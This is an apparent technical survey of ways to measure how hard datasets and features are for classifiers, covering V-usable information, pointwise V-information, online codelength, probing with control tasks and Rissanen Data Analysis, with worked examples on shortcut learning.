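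Mutual information is a poor measure of difficulty because it ignores whether any real model could extract the information. Suppose someone encrypts all 2,000 photographs with the same secret key. Each encrypted file still corresponds to exactly one photograph, so the mutual information is still 1 bit, but no practical classifier could learn to classify the files. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) use this argument in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* to motivate usable information, a measure Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019. It counts only the bits that a given family of models can extract.

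### Usable information for a dataset and for one example

Let *V* be a family of models, such as every version of BERT (a language model from 2018) that further training could produce. Write *f*[*x*](*y*) for the probability that a model *f* gives to label *y* after seeing input *x*, and *f*[∅](*y*) for the probability it gives when the input is blank. Then:

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*) for any *f* in *V*

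*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) for any *f* in *V*

usable information = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

The more usable information a dataset has, the easier it is for that family. If *V* contained every possible function, usable information would equal mutual information. For realistic families the two differ, and processing the input can increase usable information but never mutual information. Two examples of such processing are decrypting the photographs and embedding images before comparing them.

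For a model family that can detect only the grass, the best prediction gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually appears with that background. The photographs then hold 0.71 bits of usable information for that family. For a family that recognises the animal's body and is right 97% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.81 bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a score for single examples, pointwise *V*-information (PVI). If *g*′ is the best model with the input and *g* the best model without it, then

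PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*)

Here *y* is the example's recorded label. The average PVI over a dataset is its usable information. With two equally common labels, the model without the input gives each label a probability of 0.5, so PVI is 1 + log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*). If the model with the input gives the recorded label a probability of 0.95, PVI is 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 bits. If it gives that label a probability of only 0.10, PVI is 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits, so the prediction is worse than the one made without the input. PVI can't exceed 1 bit in this case, but it has no lower limit, so one confident mistake can cancel several good predictions in the average.

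When labels are not equally common, a negative PVI does not always mean a wrong answer. If 90% of examples share a label and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6 for one of them, the model's answer is right but the example's PVI is −0.58 bits.

A low PVI can have several causes, one of which is a wrong label. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs described below, one of the ten lowest-scoring test examples pairs a description of a laughing woman with the statement that she is not laughing, but is labelled as if the second followed from the first. Its PVI is −7.9 bits. A correctly labelled example can score just as badly if the model relies on a shortcut that fails on it. For the grass reader, a cow on sand has a PVI of −3.32 bits, and so does a camel on sand mislabelled as a cow. Deleting low-scoring examples as noise may therefore remove the evidence against the shortcut.

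### Training with and without the input

To estimate these quantities, Ethayarajh and colleagues train two models.

1. Train a model from the family on the inputs and labels.
2. Train a second copy on the same labels, with every input replaced by an empty string. It can learn only how common each label is.
3. For each held-out example, take the log-probability that each model gives to the recorded label, and subtract the second from the first to get PVI.
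4. Average PVI over the held-out examples.
5. Repeat with the input cut down to one field, shuffled, or stripped of everything but certain words.

The examples must be held out because a model can memorise its training labels. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, still scored its whole dataset by splitting the comments into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. Instead of using the second model, the researchers counted how common each label was in the training data.

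The final step uses a difficulty score to test for shortcuts. In SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. The table gives BERT's average PVI in bits, which has a maximum of 1.58 when the three labels are equally common.

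| What the model sees | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Only words that both sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |

Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires reading the premise, but the hypothesis alone gives BERT almost half of the information it gets from both sentences. Earlier hypothesis-only baselines had led researchers to expect this. The information must come from regularities in how the crowdworkers wrote each kind of hypothesis, which researchers call annotation artefacts. The words that the two sentences share suggest another artefact. They are most informative for entailment, and the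 easiest way to write a sentence that follows from a premise is to copy part of it. Examples with no shared words are the hardest of the entailment examples and the easiest of the contradictions.

Shuffling the words removes only 6% of the information, so SNLI rarely requires a model to use word order. This estimate comes from a new model trained on shuffled text, so a model trained on the original sentences may still use word order. In general, these tests measure what a model could learn from part of the input, not what it does learn from the whole input.

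Ethayarajh and colleagues also examined a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text held 0.724 bits of usable information for BERT. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits (68%) remained. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, ran a similar test with the language model DistilGPT2 and found that 0.563 of 0.649 bits (87%) remained. Whether such words are a shortcut is partly a matter of judgement, since slurs are often good evidence of hate speech. But a classifier that relies on them will miss hateful tweets that contain none.

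Training a new model for every word would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted one word at a time and measured how much the trained model's log-probability for the correct label fell. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, deleting "book" from ungrammatical sentences lowered it by an average of 2.7 bits. No word mattered nearly as much in grammatical sentences. Because this test keeps the same model, it shows which words that model relies on, though deleting a word can also produce a sentence unlike any in the training data.

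### What remains after a known shortcut

A dataset's total usable information, like the measures in the previous section, doesn't distinguish the concept from a shortcut, and shortcuts tend to increase it. The 2023 paper *Beyond Distribution Shift* proves a version of this for convolutional networks by comparing a dataset that has a spurious feature with one that doesn't. The proof relies on assumptions about how well the networks are trained and about prediction depth, the layer by which a network has reached its final prediction.

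If we already know about a shortcut, we can measure how much the rest of the input adds to it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, do this by comparing a model that sees only a baseline *B* with one that sees both *B* and the input:

usable information beyond *B* = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*B* and *X*)

Ethayarajh and colleagues used this method to check whether the offensive words in the tweets merely signaled negative sentiment. Given a sentiment label for each tweet, the 50 words still added 0.482 bits, almost all of their original 0.490.

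The information left after accounting for a shortcut can understate how much the intended feature provides when the two are correlated. Suppose a model family can read both the grass and the animal's body, and the body determines the label perfectly. The photographs then hold 1 bit of usable information about the label, and the body alone would give all of it. The grass alone gives 0.71 bits, which leaves 0.29 bits. This remainder is small because the grass already gives the right answer for 95% of the photographs, not because the photographs contain little information about the animal.

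Zhang and colleagues turned such comparisons into ten pass-or-fail tests for datasets. A feature is sufficient if the rest of the input adds no more than a small tolerance, usually 0.01 bits, to the information the feature provides. It is necessary if it adds more than the tolerance to the information from the rest of the input. For the tweets, offensive words are not sufficient at 0.01 bits but are at 0.1, so the result depends on the chosen tolerance.

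Zhang and colleagues also tested datasets of people's preferences between two responses, which developers use to train chatbots. They found that the difference in length between the two responses was a common artefact, and suggest it could explain why models such as GPT-4 favour longer answers when used as judges.

Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, compared four datasets in a similar way. For each, they trained a small network on a few counts, such as the share of punctuation marks and of common words like "the", and a large language model on the full text. They defined task-specific information as the small network's average loss minus the language model's, where loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label. They measured it in nats, which are natural-logarithm units of about 1.44 bits each.

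| Dataset | Task | Beyond punctuation and common words | Also beyond shared words | First value as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 0.68 | 0.64 | 62% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 0.43 | – | 62% |
| Yelp | Positive or negative business review | 0.41 | – | 59% |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.31 | 0.23 | 45% |

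Zhu and colleagues conclude that MNLI, a more varied dataset similar to SNLI, requires about 2.2 times as much task-specific information as QQP. Some of that gap exists because MNLI has three labels while QQP and IMDB have two, so its maximum is 1.10 nats rather than 0.69. MNLI and IMDB require equal shares of their maximums. QQP still requires the smallest share, and allowing for shared words lowers its value by a quarter.

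A low value can mean either that the counts already predict the labels well or that the language model has learned little from the text. Random labels would score about zero. The values account only for the shortcuts the researchers listed, so an unlisted one, such as the wording of MNLI's hypotheses, counts as task-specific information.

The estimates also depend on the amount of training data. Those for IMDB, Yelp and QQP stayed fairly stable until only about 5% of the data was left, while those for MNLI began to fluctuate at 25%. With less data, the language model's loss rose faster than the shortcut model's, which suggests that the shortcuts can be learned from fewer examples. Codelength, the subject of the next section, measures this directly.

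Researchers have adapted the same subtraction to judge written explanations of a model's answers. *REV* (2022) measures how much information an explanation adds beyond a sentence that only restates the answer. *RORA* (2024) also makes the evaluating model ignore features of the explanation that leak the answer.

### Feature complexity across the layers of a network

Usable information can also measure a feature's availability, by how well a model can predict the feature rather than the label. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel and colleagues measured this for 10,000 features of a ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet.

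Each feature was a direction in the activations of the network's last layer before the output. The researchers found these directions with an algorithm that rebuilds each image's activations as a weighted sum of them, and the weights are the values of the features. They then trained linear probes to predict each feature's value from the activations at different depths of the network. For this kind of probe, usable information equals the feature's variance, which is typically about 1, times *R*², the share of that variance that the probe explains. The complexity score is 1 minus the average over the layers:

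*K* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ usable information at layer ℓ

For example, in a four-layer network, a feature with variance 1 has a *K* of 0.04 if the probes explain 90%, 95%, 100% and 100% of the variance, and 0.65 if they explain 0%, 10%, 30% and 100%. In practice the scores fell between 0 (simple) and 1 (complex), although one sentence in the paper describes the scale the other way round.

Detectors for grass, sky, straight lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks were measured as simple, and detectors for ears, whiskers and insect legs as complex. So in the cow photographs, the background is probably more available to a network like this one than parts of the animal are. More complex features tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5. By the end of training, the features that contributed most to the network's decisions were mostly simple, which was not yet true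 after the first pass through the data. Removing the complex features as a group still lowered accuracy.

Because *K* ignores the labels, it can't be used to identify shortcuts without a measure of predictivity. It also covers only features that the network has learned, so an animal's shape gets no score if the network never learns to recognise it. The method assumes that each layer presents every feature in the form easiest for a linear probe to read. Where this assumption fails, *K* overstates the complexity. Fel and colleagues note that it clearly fails early in training, which makes their comparisons over time less certain than those at the end.

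### Dependence on the model, the training run and calibration

Usable information is defined for a family of models, so different families should give different values. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the highest estimate from BART, followed by BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, the same order as the models' accuracies. The models' PVI scores for individual examples were largely consistent, with correlations above 0.80. On CoLA, which has less usable information, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. A single example's score is therefore least reliable on the datasets that are hardest for models.

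At least on SNLI, the random seed affected scores less than the length of training did. Scores from BERT models trained with different seeds had correlations above 0.85, while the correlation between BERT's scores after one pass through the training data and after ten was 0.76. By the tenth pass, the estimate of usable information had fallen to its lowest point for all four models, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

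Accuracy and usable information can diverge like this because usable information depends on calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If the grass reader always assigns its answer a probability of 95%, the estimate is 0.71 bits. If it gives the same answers but always assigns them 99.9%, the estimate drops to 0.50 bits, because each mistake now contributes about −9 bits to the average. With enough overconfidence, the estimate would fall below zero, though true usable information cannot. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest better calibration as a topic for future work. In the meantime, it makes sense to stop training when the held-out loss is lowest and to check whether more training data would still change the estimate. On SNLI, training on 80% of the data gave the same estimate as training on all of it.

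Training two copies of a very large model may be too expensive. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the training with two prompts, each containing a few worked examples. One prompt included the inputs and the other left them blank. Scores from prompts with different examples had an average correlation of 0.55, and scores from prompts with different numbers of examples had an average correlation of 0.44. The medians were higher, at 0.71 and 0.74, but between a fifth and a third of the comparisons had correlations below 0.3.

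Lu and colleagues call the scores stable, partly because the average score did not differ significantly between sets of examples. But the scores of individual examples could still differ, and anyone looking for hard or mislabelled examples needs those to be stable. The blank prompt also seems to be a poor baseline. On SNLI, the examples that GPT-3 labelled correctly had an average score of 2.51 bits, although the maximum is 1.58 if the baseline matches the frequencies of three equally common labels. With no input, GPT-3 apparently gave the correct labels a probability well below one third, which inflated the scores.

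### Choosing between metrics for single examples

PVI has many competitors. Cook, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, trained 220 text classifiers on five health-related tasks, such as detecting depression from interview transcripts, and compared seven metrics:

- PVI
- the average loss during training
- how often a model forgot an example it had previously classified correctly
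- difficulty according to item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each classifier as a student taking an exam
- the chance that a pool of seven simpler classifiers gets the example wrong
- the distance from the cut-off between the classes
- sentence length

Average loss had moderate rank correlations with item-response difficulty (0.43) and forgetting (0.42), and a weaker one with the error rate of the simpler classifiers (0.36). Cook and colleagues conclude that storing the loss, which training computes anyway, captures much of what metrics that need more computation do. Loss may be good enough for a rough ranking, but with correlations this low, two metrics would often rank different examples as the hardest.

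They also found that PVI did not track the loss, which is hard to reconcile with its definition. When two labels are equally common, PVI is exactly 1 minus the loss in bits, so both measures should give the same ranking of examples from hardest to easiest. Four of the five tasks had roughly balanced labels, because the researchers had split a numerical score at its median. They probably calculated PVI differently. Their appendix describes it as a difference in entropy between the two models' output probabilities, and entropy reflects how confident a model is, whether or not it is right. If they did use entropy, their result is not evidence about PVI as Ethayarajh and colleagues defined it.

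Difficulty scores seem to be a poor guide for choosing training examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) used five of them, including PVI, to select the hardest examples for training two language models on multiple-choice questions. Which score worked best varied by dataset, and choosing examples at random often worked as well or better. The hardest examples tended to cover only part of the range of inputs, and model accuracy fell as selections became less representative (correlations from −0.71 to −0.90).

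Metrics can also disagree about whether weakening a shortcut makes a dataset harder. In *Measuring Adversarial Datasets*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared IMDB film reviews with versions that people had minimally edited to reverse their sentiment. The edited reviews had a slightly higher PVI, which suggests an easier dataset, but less spurious bias, which Bai and colleagues interpret as a sign of a harder one. They did not report either difference as significant, but the two results are compatible, because a dataset can lose a shortcut and still become easier if its intended feature becomes easier to use.

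## Measuring how much data a feature takes to learn

Two features can give a classifier the same final accuracy but take very different amounts of data to learn. Suppose a photo agency prints its watermark on nearly all of its cow pictures and almost none of its camel pictures, so in this collection the watermark predicts the label as well as the animal's body does. A classifier might need 100 photographs to learn to use the watermark and 400 to learn to use the body. After 1,000 photographs, it would score the same with either. Usable information would also be the same, because it depends only on the loss at the end of training.

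The learning curve, which plots loss against the number of training examples, shows the difference. Codelength summarizes that curve as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs and learns as the labels arrive.

### The online code

A sender has 1,000 labelled photographs and wants to send the labels to a receiver who has only the photographs. Half the photographs show cows, so without a model each label takes 1 bit. A model that predicts the labels shortens the message, because a label with a predicted probability of *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. The model's average loss is therefore the average number of bits per label. A label can take a fraction of a bit because the code packs many labels into one message.

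The receiver also needs the model, and sending a neural network's weights could take far more than 1,000 bits. The online code, or prequential code, avoids sending them. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the architecture, the training algorithm and the random seed, and then proceed as follows.

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels at the uniform rate, which is log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* classes.
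2. Both sides train a model on all the labels sent so far. They use the same seed and the same data, so they end up with identical weights.
3. The sender encodes the next block with that model, and the receiver decodes it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label, and add up the bits.

If the first block has *n*₁ labels, the total is

*L* = *n*₁ log₂ *K* + Σ −log₂ *p*ₛ(*y*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ)

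where the sum runs over all later labels and *p*ₛ is the model trained on the blocks before label *i*. In practice nobody sends anything. A researcher trains the model on larger and larger subsets and records its loss on the next block each time. Every label counts before the model trains on it, so merely memorising old labels doesn't shorten the code.

To measure the watermark and the body separately, we could make two versions of the photographs, one that shows only the corner with the watermark and one that shows only the animal. Say we send the 1,000 labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. With the watermark, the losses are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 bits per label:

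100 × 1 + 100 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.1 + 600 × 0.05 = 170 bits

With the body, they are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05:

100 × 1 + 100 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.6 + 600 × 0.05 = 340 bits

Both end at a loss of 0.05, but the body takes twice as many bits.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied the online code, which predates deep learning, to image classifiers. They found that deep networks compress labels well despite having an enormous number of parameters. An alternative, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the weights, and it gave much longer codes on the same images.

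### Rule cost and noise

A codelength mixes two things: the cost of learning the rule and the noise that remains once the model has learned it. To separate them, multiply the final loss by the number of labels and subtract:

rule cost = *L* − *n* × final loss

The rule cost is the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. The table adds two cases to the worked example. In the first, the photographs show only the ground. Grass is easy to learn but predicts the wrong label about 5% of the time, which leaves a final loss of roughly 0.3 bits per label. In the second, the labels are random.

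| What the model can use | Loss in each block (bits per label) | Codelength | Noise | Rule cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 170 | 50 | 120 |
| Animal's body | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.05 | 340 | 50 | 290 |
| Grass | 1, 0.35, 0.3, 0.3 | 375 | 300 | 75 |
| Nothing (random labels) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The grass has a longer total codelength than the body but a much lower rule cost. Total codelength reflects both predictivity and availability, while rule cost is closer to availability alone. Someone who looks only at the total could miss an easy shortcut because noise lengthens its code.

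Rule cost is also ambiguous on its own, since it is low both for very easy features and for labels that nothing predicts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about data in general. It uses the area under the loss curve and above the final loss as a rough estimate of how much structure a model can learn from a dataset. This area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for simple data, where the loss falls at once. So it's worth reporting the noise as well, to tell the two cases apart.

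As with usable information, the final loss should come from held-out examples. If a network had memorised the 1,000 random labels, subtracting its training loss would attribute nearly 1,000 bits to learning a rule, although there is no rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the held-out loss instead, which gives about zero for random labels. The result can be negative if training continues so long that predictions on new examples get worse.

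The split is still approximate. Finzi and colleagues explain that the codelength and the part subtracted from it are both upper bounds on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper bounds isn't a bound on anything. They compared this simple estimate with a more rigorous one that takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The simple estimate was typically several times larger, but both methods ranked datasets similarly. The simple estimate therefore seems good enough for ranking features, but not for saying that a feature "contains" 120 bits.

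### Real and random labels for the same words

The most direct test of codelength comes from research on probes. ELMo, a language model from 2018, represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers at each of several layers. To test whether these numbers encode grammar, researchers train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from them. A high score may mean that ELMo has encoded the grammar, or that the probe has memorised which words are usually nouns.

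In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task that gives every distinct word a random tag, drawn from the 45 real tags in their usual proportions, and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the control tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags, while a network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe's selectivity is 26.0 points and the network's is 4.5.

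Hewitt and Liang could make the network more selective by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, or by training it on fewer sentences. The second fix suggests that the real tags take less data to learn. Voita and Titov (2020) measured this directly in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They computed online codelengths for the same tags, using about 950,000 training words and a probe with two hidden layers.

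| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word alone, no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, probably because this layer identifies the word but not its context. The random tags depend only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the rest of the sentence. Yet the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits, because the probe had to learn them more or less word by word.

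Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At layer 0, eight of the ten had higher accuracy on the random tags, but all ten had shorter codelengths for the real tags. Codelength also depended less on the random seed. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed from one seed to another, while their codelengths stayed well apart.

They also computed the variational code, which gave similar results and removed unneeded units from the probe during training. At layer 0, the probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 units in the two layers that started with 1,000 each, while the probe for the control tags kept 214 and 137. In this case, the rule that took little data to learn also fit in a small network.

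Another experiment replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. On a larger set of part-of-speech tags, accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the codelength rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. Training had therefore made the tags much easier to read from that layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word like "love" a single tag, when in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for a control task only memorises, so the task differs from real tagging in more than its randomness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on control tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't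 already contain the information a random task needs.

Neither objection seriously weakens Voita and Titov's result. They needed two sets of labels, one already known to have the stronger regularity, and codelength ranked them correctly while accuracy didn't. The result is weaker evidence about real features, where the differences are usually subtler than the difference between grammatical and random tags.

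A control can also test for reliance on one known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to tell which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning recover the answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position. Similarly, one could shuffle the pneumonia labels within each hospital and measure how much better a classifier does on the real labels.

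### Rissanen Data Analysis

Voita and Titov used codelength to study a model's activations. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, turned it on datasets. The method takes its name from Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the principle of minimum description length. It asks whether a capability, such as seeing word order or knowing the answer to a simpler question, helps to predict the labels. In theory, a capability *f* is useful if access to it lowers the labels' Kolmogorov complexity. Because that is uncomputable, Perez and colleagues compare online codelengths instead:

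*L*(labels | inputs, *f*) < *L*(labels | inputs)

The first test used CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of questions about images, where the right result was known in advance. For a question such as "Are there more cubes than spheres?", adding the number of cubes and the number of spheres to the question shortened the code, as expected. The code shortened less for questions that still required looking at the image.

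The results for HotpotQA show why the whole learning curve matters. Its questions are supposed to require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and researchers disagreed about whether splitting them into simpler questions helps. Perez and colleagues marked the paragraphs that answered the simpler questions, which shortened the code for both a pretrained model and one trained from scratch. For the pretrained model, the benefit grew as its loss began to fall, then shrank once the model had enough data to learn the task without help. Earlier studies that saw little benefit had looked only at final performance, where the benefit is smallest.

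The same method can measure the effect of removing information. The researchers shuffled the words in up to 10,000 examples from each of several language datasets. On MNLI, an entailment dataset, the code was about 50% as long as one based only on label frequencies when the words were in order, and about 75% as long when they were shuffled. On CoLA, a grammar dataset, the shuffled sentences didn't help compress the labels at all.

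The MNLI result looks very different from that of Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found that shuffling the words removes 6% of the usable information in SNLI. The datasets and models differ, and so does the amount of training data. SNLI has hundreds of thousands of examples, and a model trained on that many may learn to get the answer without word order. With 10,000 examples or fewer, word order seems to greatly reduce how much the model has to learn.

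Some of the tests are meant to detect shortcuts directly. Models given only the length of the text could slightly compress the labels of four datasets, including SNLI. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, hiding masculine words lengthened the code more than hiding feminine words did. Counting words would not have revealed this difference, because feminine words were more common (2.7% of words against 2.2%) and evenly spread across the two labels.

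To test the cow photographs, we could hide the ground in one version and the animal in another. If hiding the animal barely lengthened the code, a classifier could learn the labels almost as easily without it. But the ground might still be a shortcut even if hiding it had the same small effect, because the classifier could use something equally easy instead, such as the watermark. It's safer to measure each suspect feature alone as well as the dataset without it.

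### Choices that change the codelength

**Block sizes.** In the worked example, 100 of the watermark's 170 bits come from the first block, before the model has learned anything. Suppose we split that block into 10 labels and 90, and the loss with the watermark falls to 0.4 bits per label after the first 10. The watermark's codelength drops to 116 bits. If the model learns nothing about the body from 10 photographs, the body's codelength stays at 340 bits, which is now 2.9 times the watermark's instead of twice.

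A large first block hides the differences between easy features, which matter most in a search for shortcuts. Retraining after every label would be ideal but takes too long on large datasets. Perez and colleagues start with 64 labels and use nine blocks, with each boundary a constant multiple of the one before. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total each time. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) instead saves time by updating one probe continuously, with older examples mixed into each new batch.

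**Dataset size.** *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) repeated the ELMo experiment with different amounts of data. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labelled words, but with 474,838 layer 1 had the shortest, 43% shorter than layer 0's. The ranking of features can also change with dataset size, as it does for the grass and the body in the table between 400 and 1,000 photographs.

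Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss ε in advance. We can then add up only the loss above the target, or count the examples needed to reach it. With a target of 0.1 nats, layer 1 reached it within 237,967 words and layer 2 within 474,838, while layer 0 never did. The count is easy to interpret, and if the data runs out before the target is reached, it gives a lower bound instead of a misleading ranking. But choosing the target takes judgement. With ε at 0.1 bits, the grass in the worked example would never reach the target, however quickly a classifier learned it.

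**Tuning and calibration.** Models trained on 64 examples are often overconfident, which lengthens the code, just as it lowers estimates of usable information. A badly tuned model can easily do worse than the uniform rate on the early blocks. Perez and colleagues set aside a tenth of the labels sent so far to choose training settings and, for most of their text datasets, to correct the model's confidence. Tuning the model more carefully for one feature than for another will shorten that feature's code without the feature being any easier to learn.

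**Order and random seeds.** The code depends on the order of the examples and the network's initialization. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, averaged over 100 runs for their small synthetic tasks. Perez and colleagues used five runs, which is more realistic for large models, and reported the standard error. Differences smaller than that error shouldn't count.

### Comparing codelengths from the same learner

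The online code counts the bits needed to send the labels, but not those needed to describe the learner. It assumes that the sender and receiver already share the architecture, the training algorithm and any pretrained weights. A learner with all 1,000 labels stored in its weights would need almost no bits after the first block, but that wouldn't make the dataset easy. A codelength therefore measures how much a particular learner still has to learn, and it can be short because the feature is simple or because information about it was already built into the learner.

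Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on four examples such as "aaaabaaaa → b", which fit both the rule "output the middle symbol" and the rule "output the fifth symbol". They then measured how many nats each network needed to encode further examples that followed one rule or the other.

| Network | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.84 | 35.04 |
| Convolutional network | 202.64 | 0.00 |

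Which rule is simpler depends on the classifier. The middle-symbol rule is easier for the transformer, while the fifth-symbol rule is easier for the convolutional network. This dependence is also why codelength is a candidate for predicting which feature a given classifier will use.

Smaller changes, such as a different probe design, also affect the measurement. Voita and Titov call their results stable across probe designs, and the real tags did have a shorter codelength than the control tags with every probe. But the codelength of the control tags at layer 0 ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits depending on the probe, while that of the real tags stayed between 163 and 173. The same random tags therefore had a codelength 1.7 to 2.7 times that of the real ones. Donoway and colleagues note that even the learning rate can matter, since a higher one may produce a better final model but worse predictions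 during training.

Perez and colleagues reduce this dependence by training ten models and encoding each block with whichever gives the shortest code. Telling the receiver which model to use adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per block. They describe codelength as measuring an intrinsic property of the dataset, which seems too strong because the result still depends on which ten models they picked. But they rightly interpret a codelength only relative to others from the same learner.

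For the photographs, that means training the same network from the same starting weights on the same number of labels, in the same blocks, and changing only the input. A network pretrained on ImageNet probably has a grass detector already, so grass would have a shorter codelength with that network than with one starting from random weights. If people will use the pretrained network, its codelengths are the relevant ones.

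## Predicting which feature a classifier will use

A codelength measures how hard a feature is to learn, but a dataset often has several predictive features that a classifier might use. The usual hypothesis is that training has a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules even when more complicated ones fit the data as well or better. If this bias is strong, a classifier will rely on a shortcut that is much simpler than the intended feature, and will fail when the shortcut gives the wrong label. To test this, researchers build datasets that contain both features, measure how hard each one is to learn, and check which label the trained classifier predicts when the features conflict.

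### Relative codelength and contradicting examples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, wanted to explain a mistake BERT makes after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Once fine-tuned on MNLI, BERT tends to infer from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. The training data also contains some evidence against the shortcut, since 10% of the examples with this kind of word overlap are not entailments.

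Lovering and colleagues suspected that two quantities determine which feature a model uses: how easy the intended feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and how many training examples contradict the shortcut. In their datasets, the intended feature always determines the label. Most training examples have both features (label 1) or neither (label 0), so either feature predicts their labels. The rest contradict the shortcut because they have it but lack the intended feature, so their label is 0. The researchers varied the share of these contradicting examples from 0 to 50%.

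Relative codelength compares the two features by dividing the shortcut's online codelength by the intended feature's. It is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to learn.

The first experiment used a small recurrent network trained on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the relative codelength was about 1.26, and the network stopped making errors on shortcut-only sequences once 0.1% of the training data contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the relative codelength was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

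They then fine-tuned language models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, using 20 datasets of about 2,000 generated sentences each. In one dataset, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which the model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between this share and relative codelength was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The models needed more contradicting examples when the intended feature was harder relative to the shortcut. When the intended feature was clearly easier, they used it even without contradicting examples.

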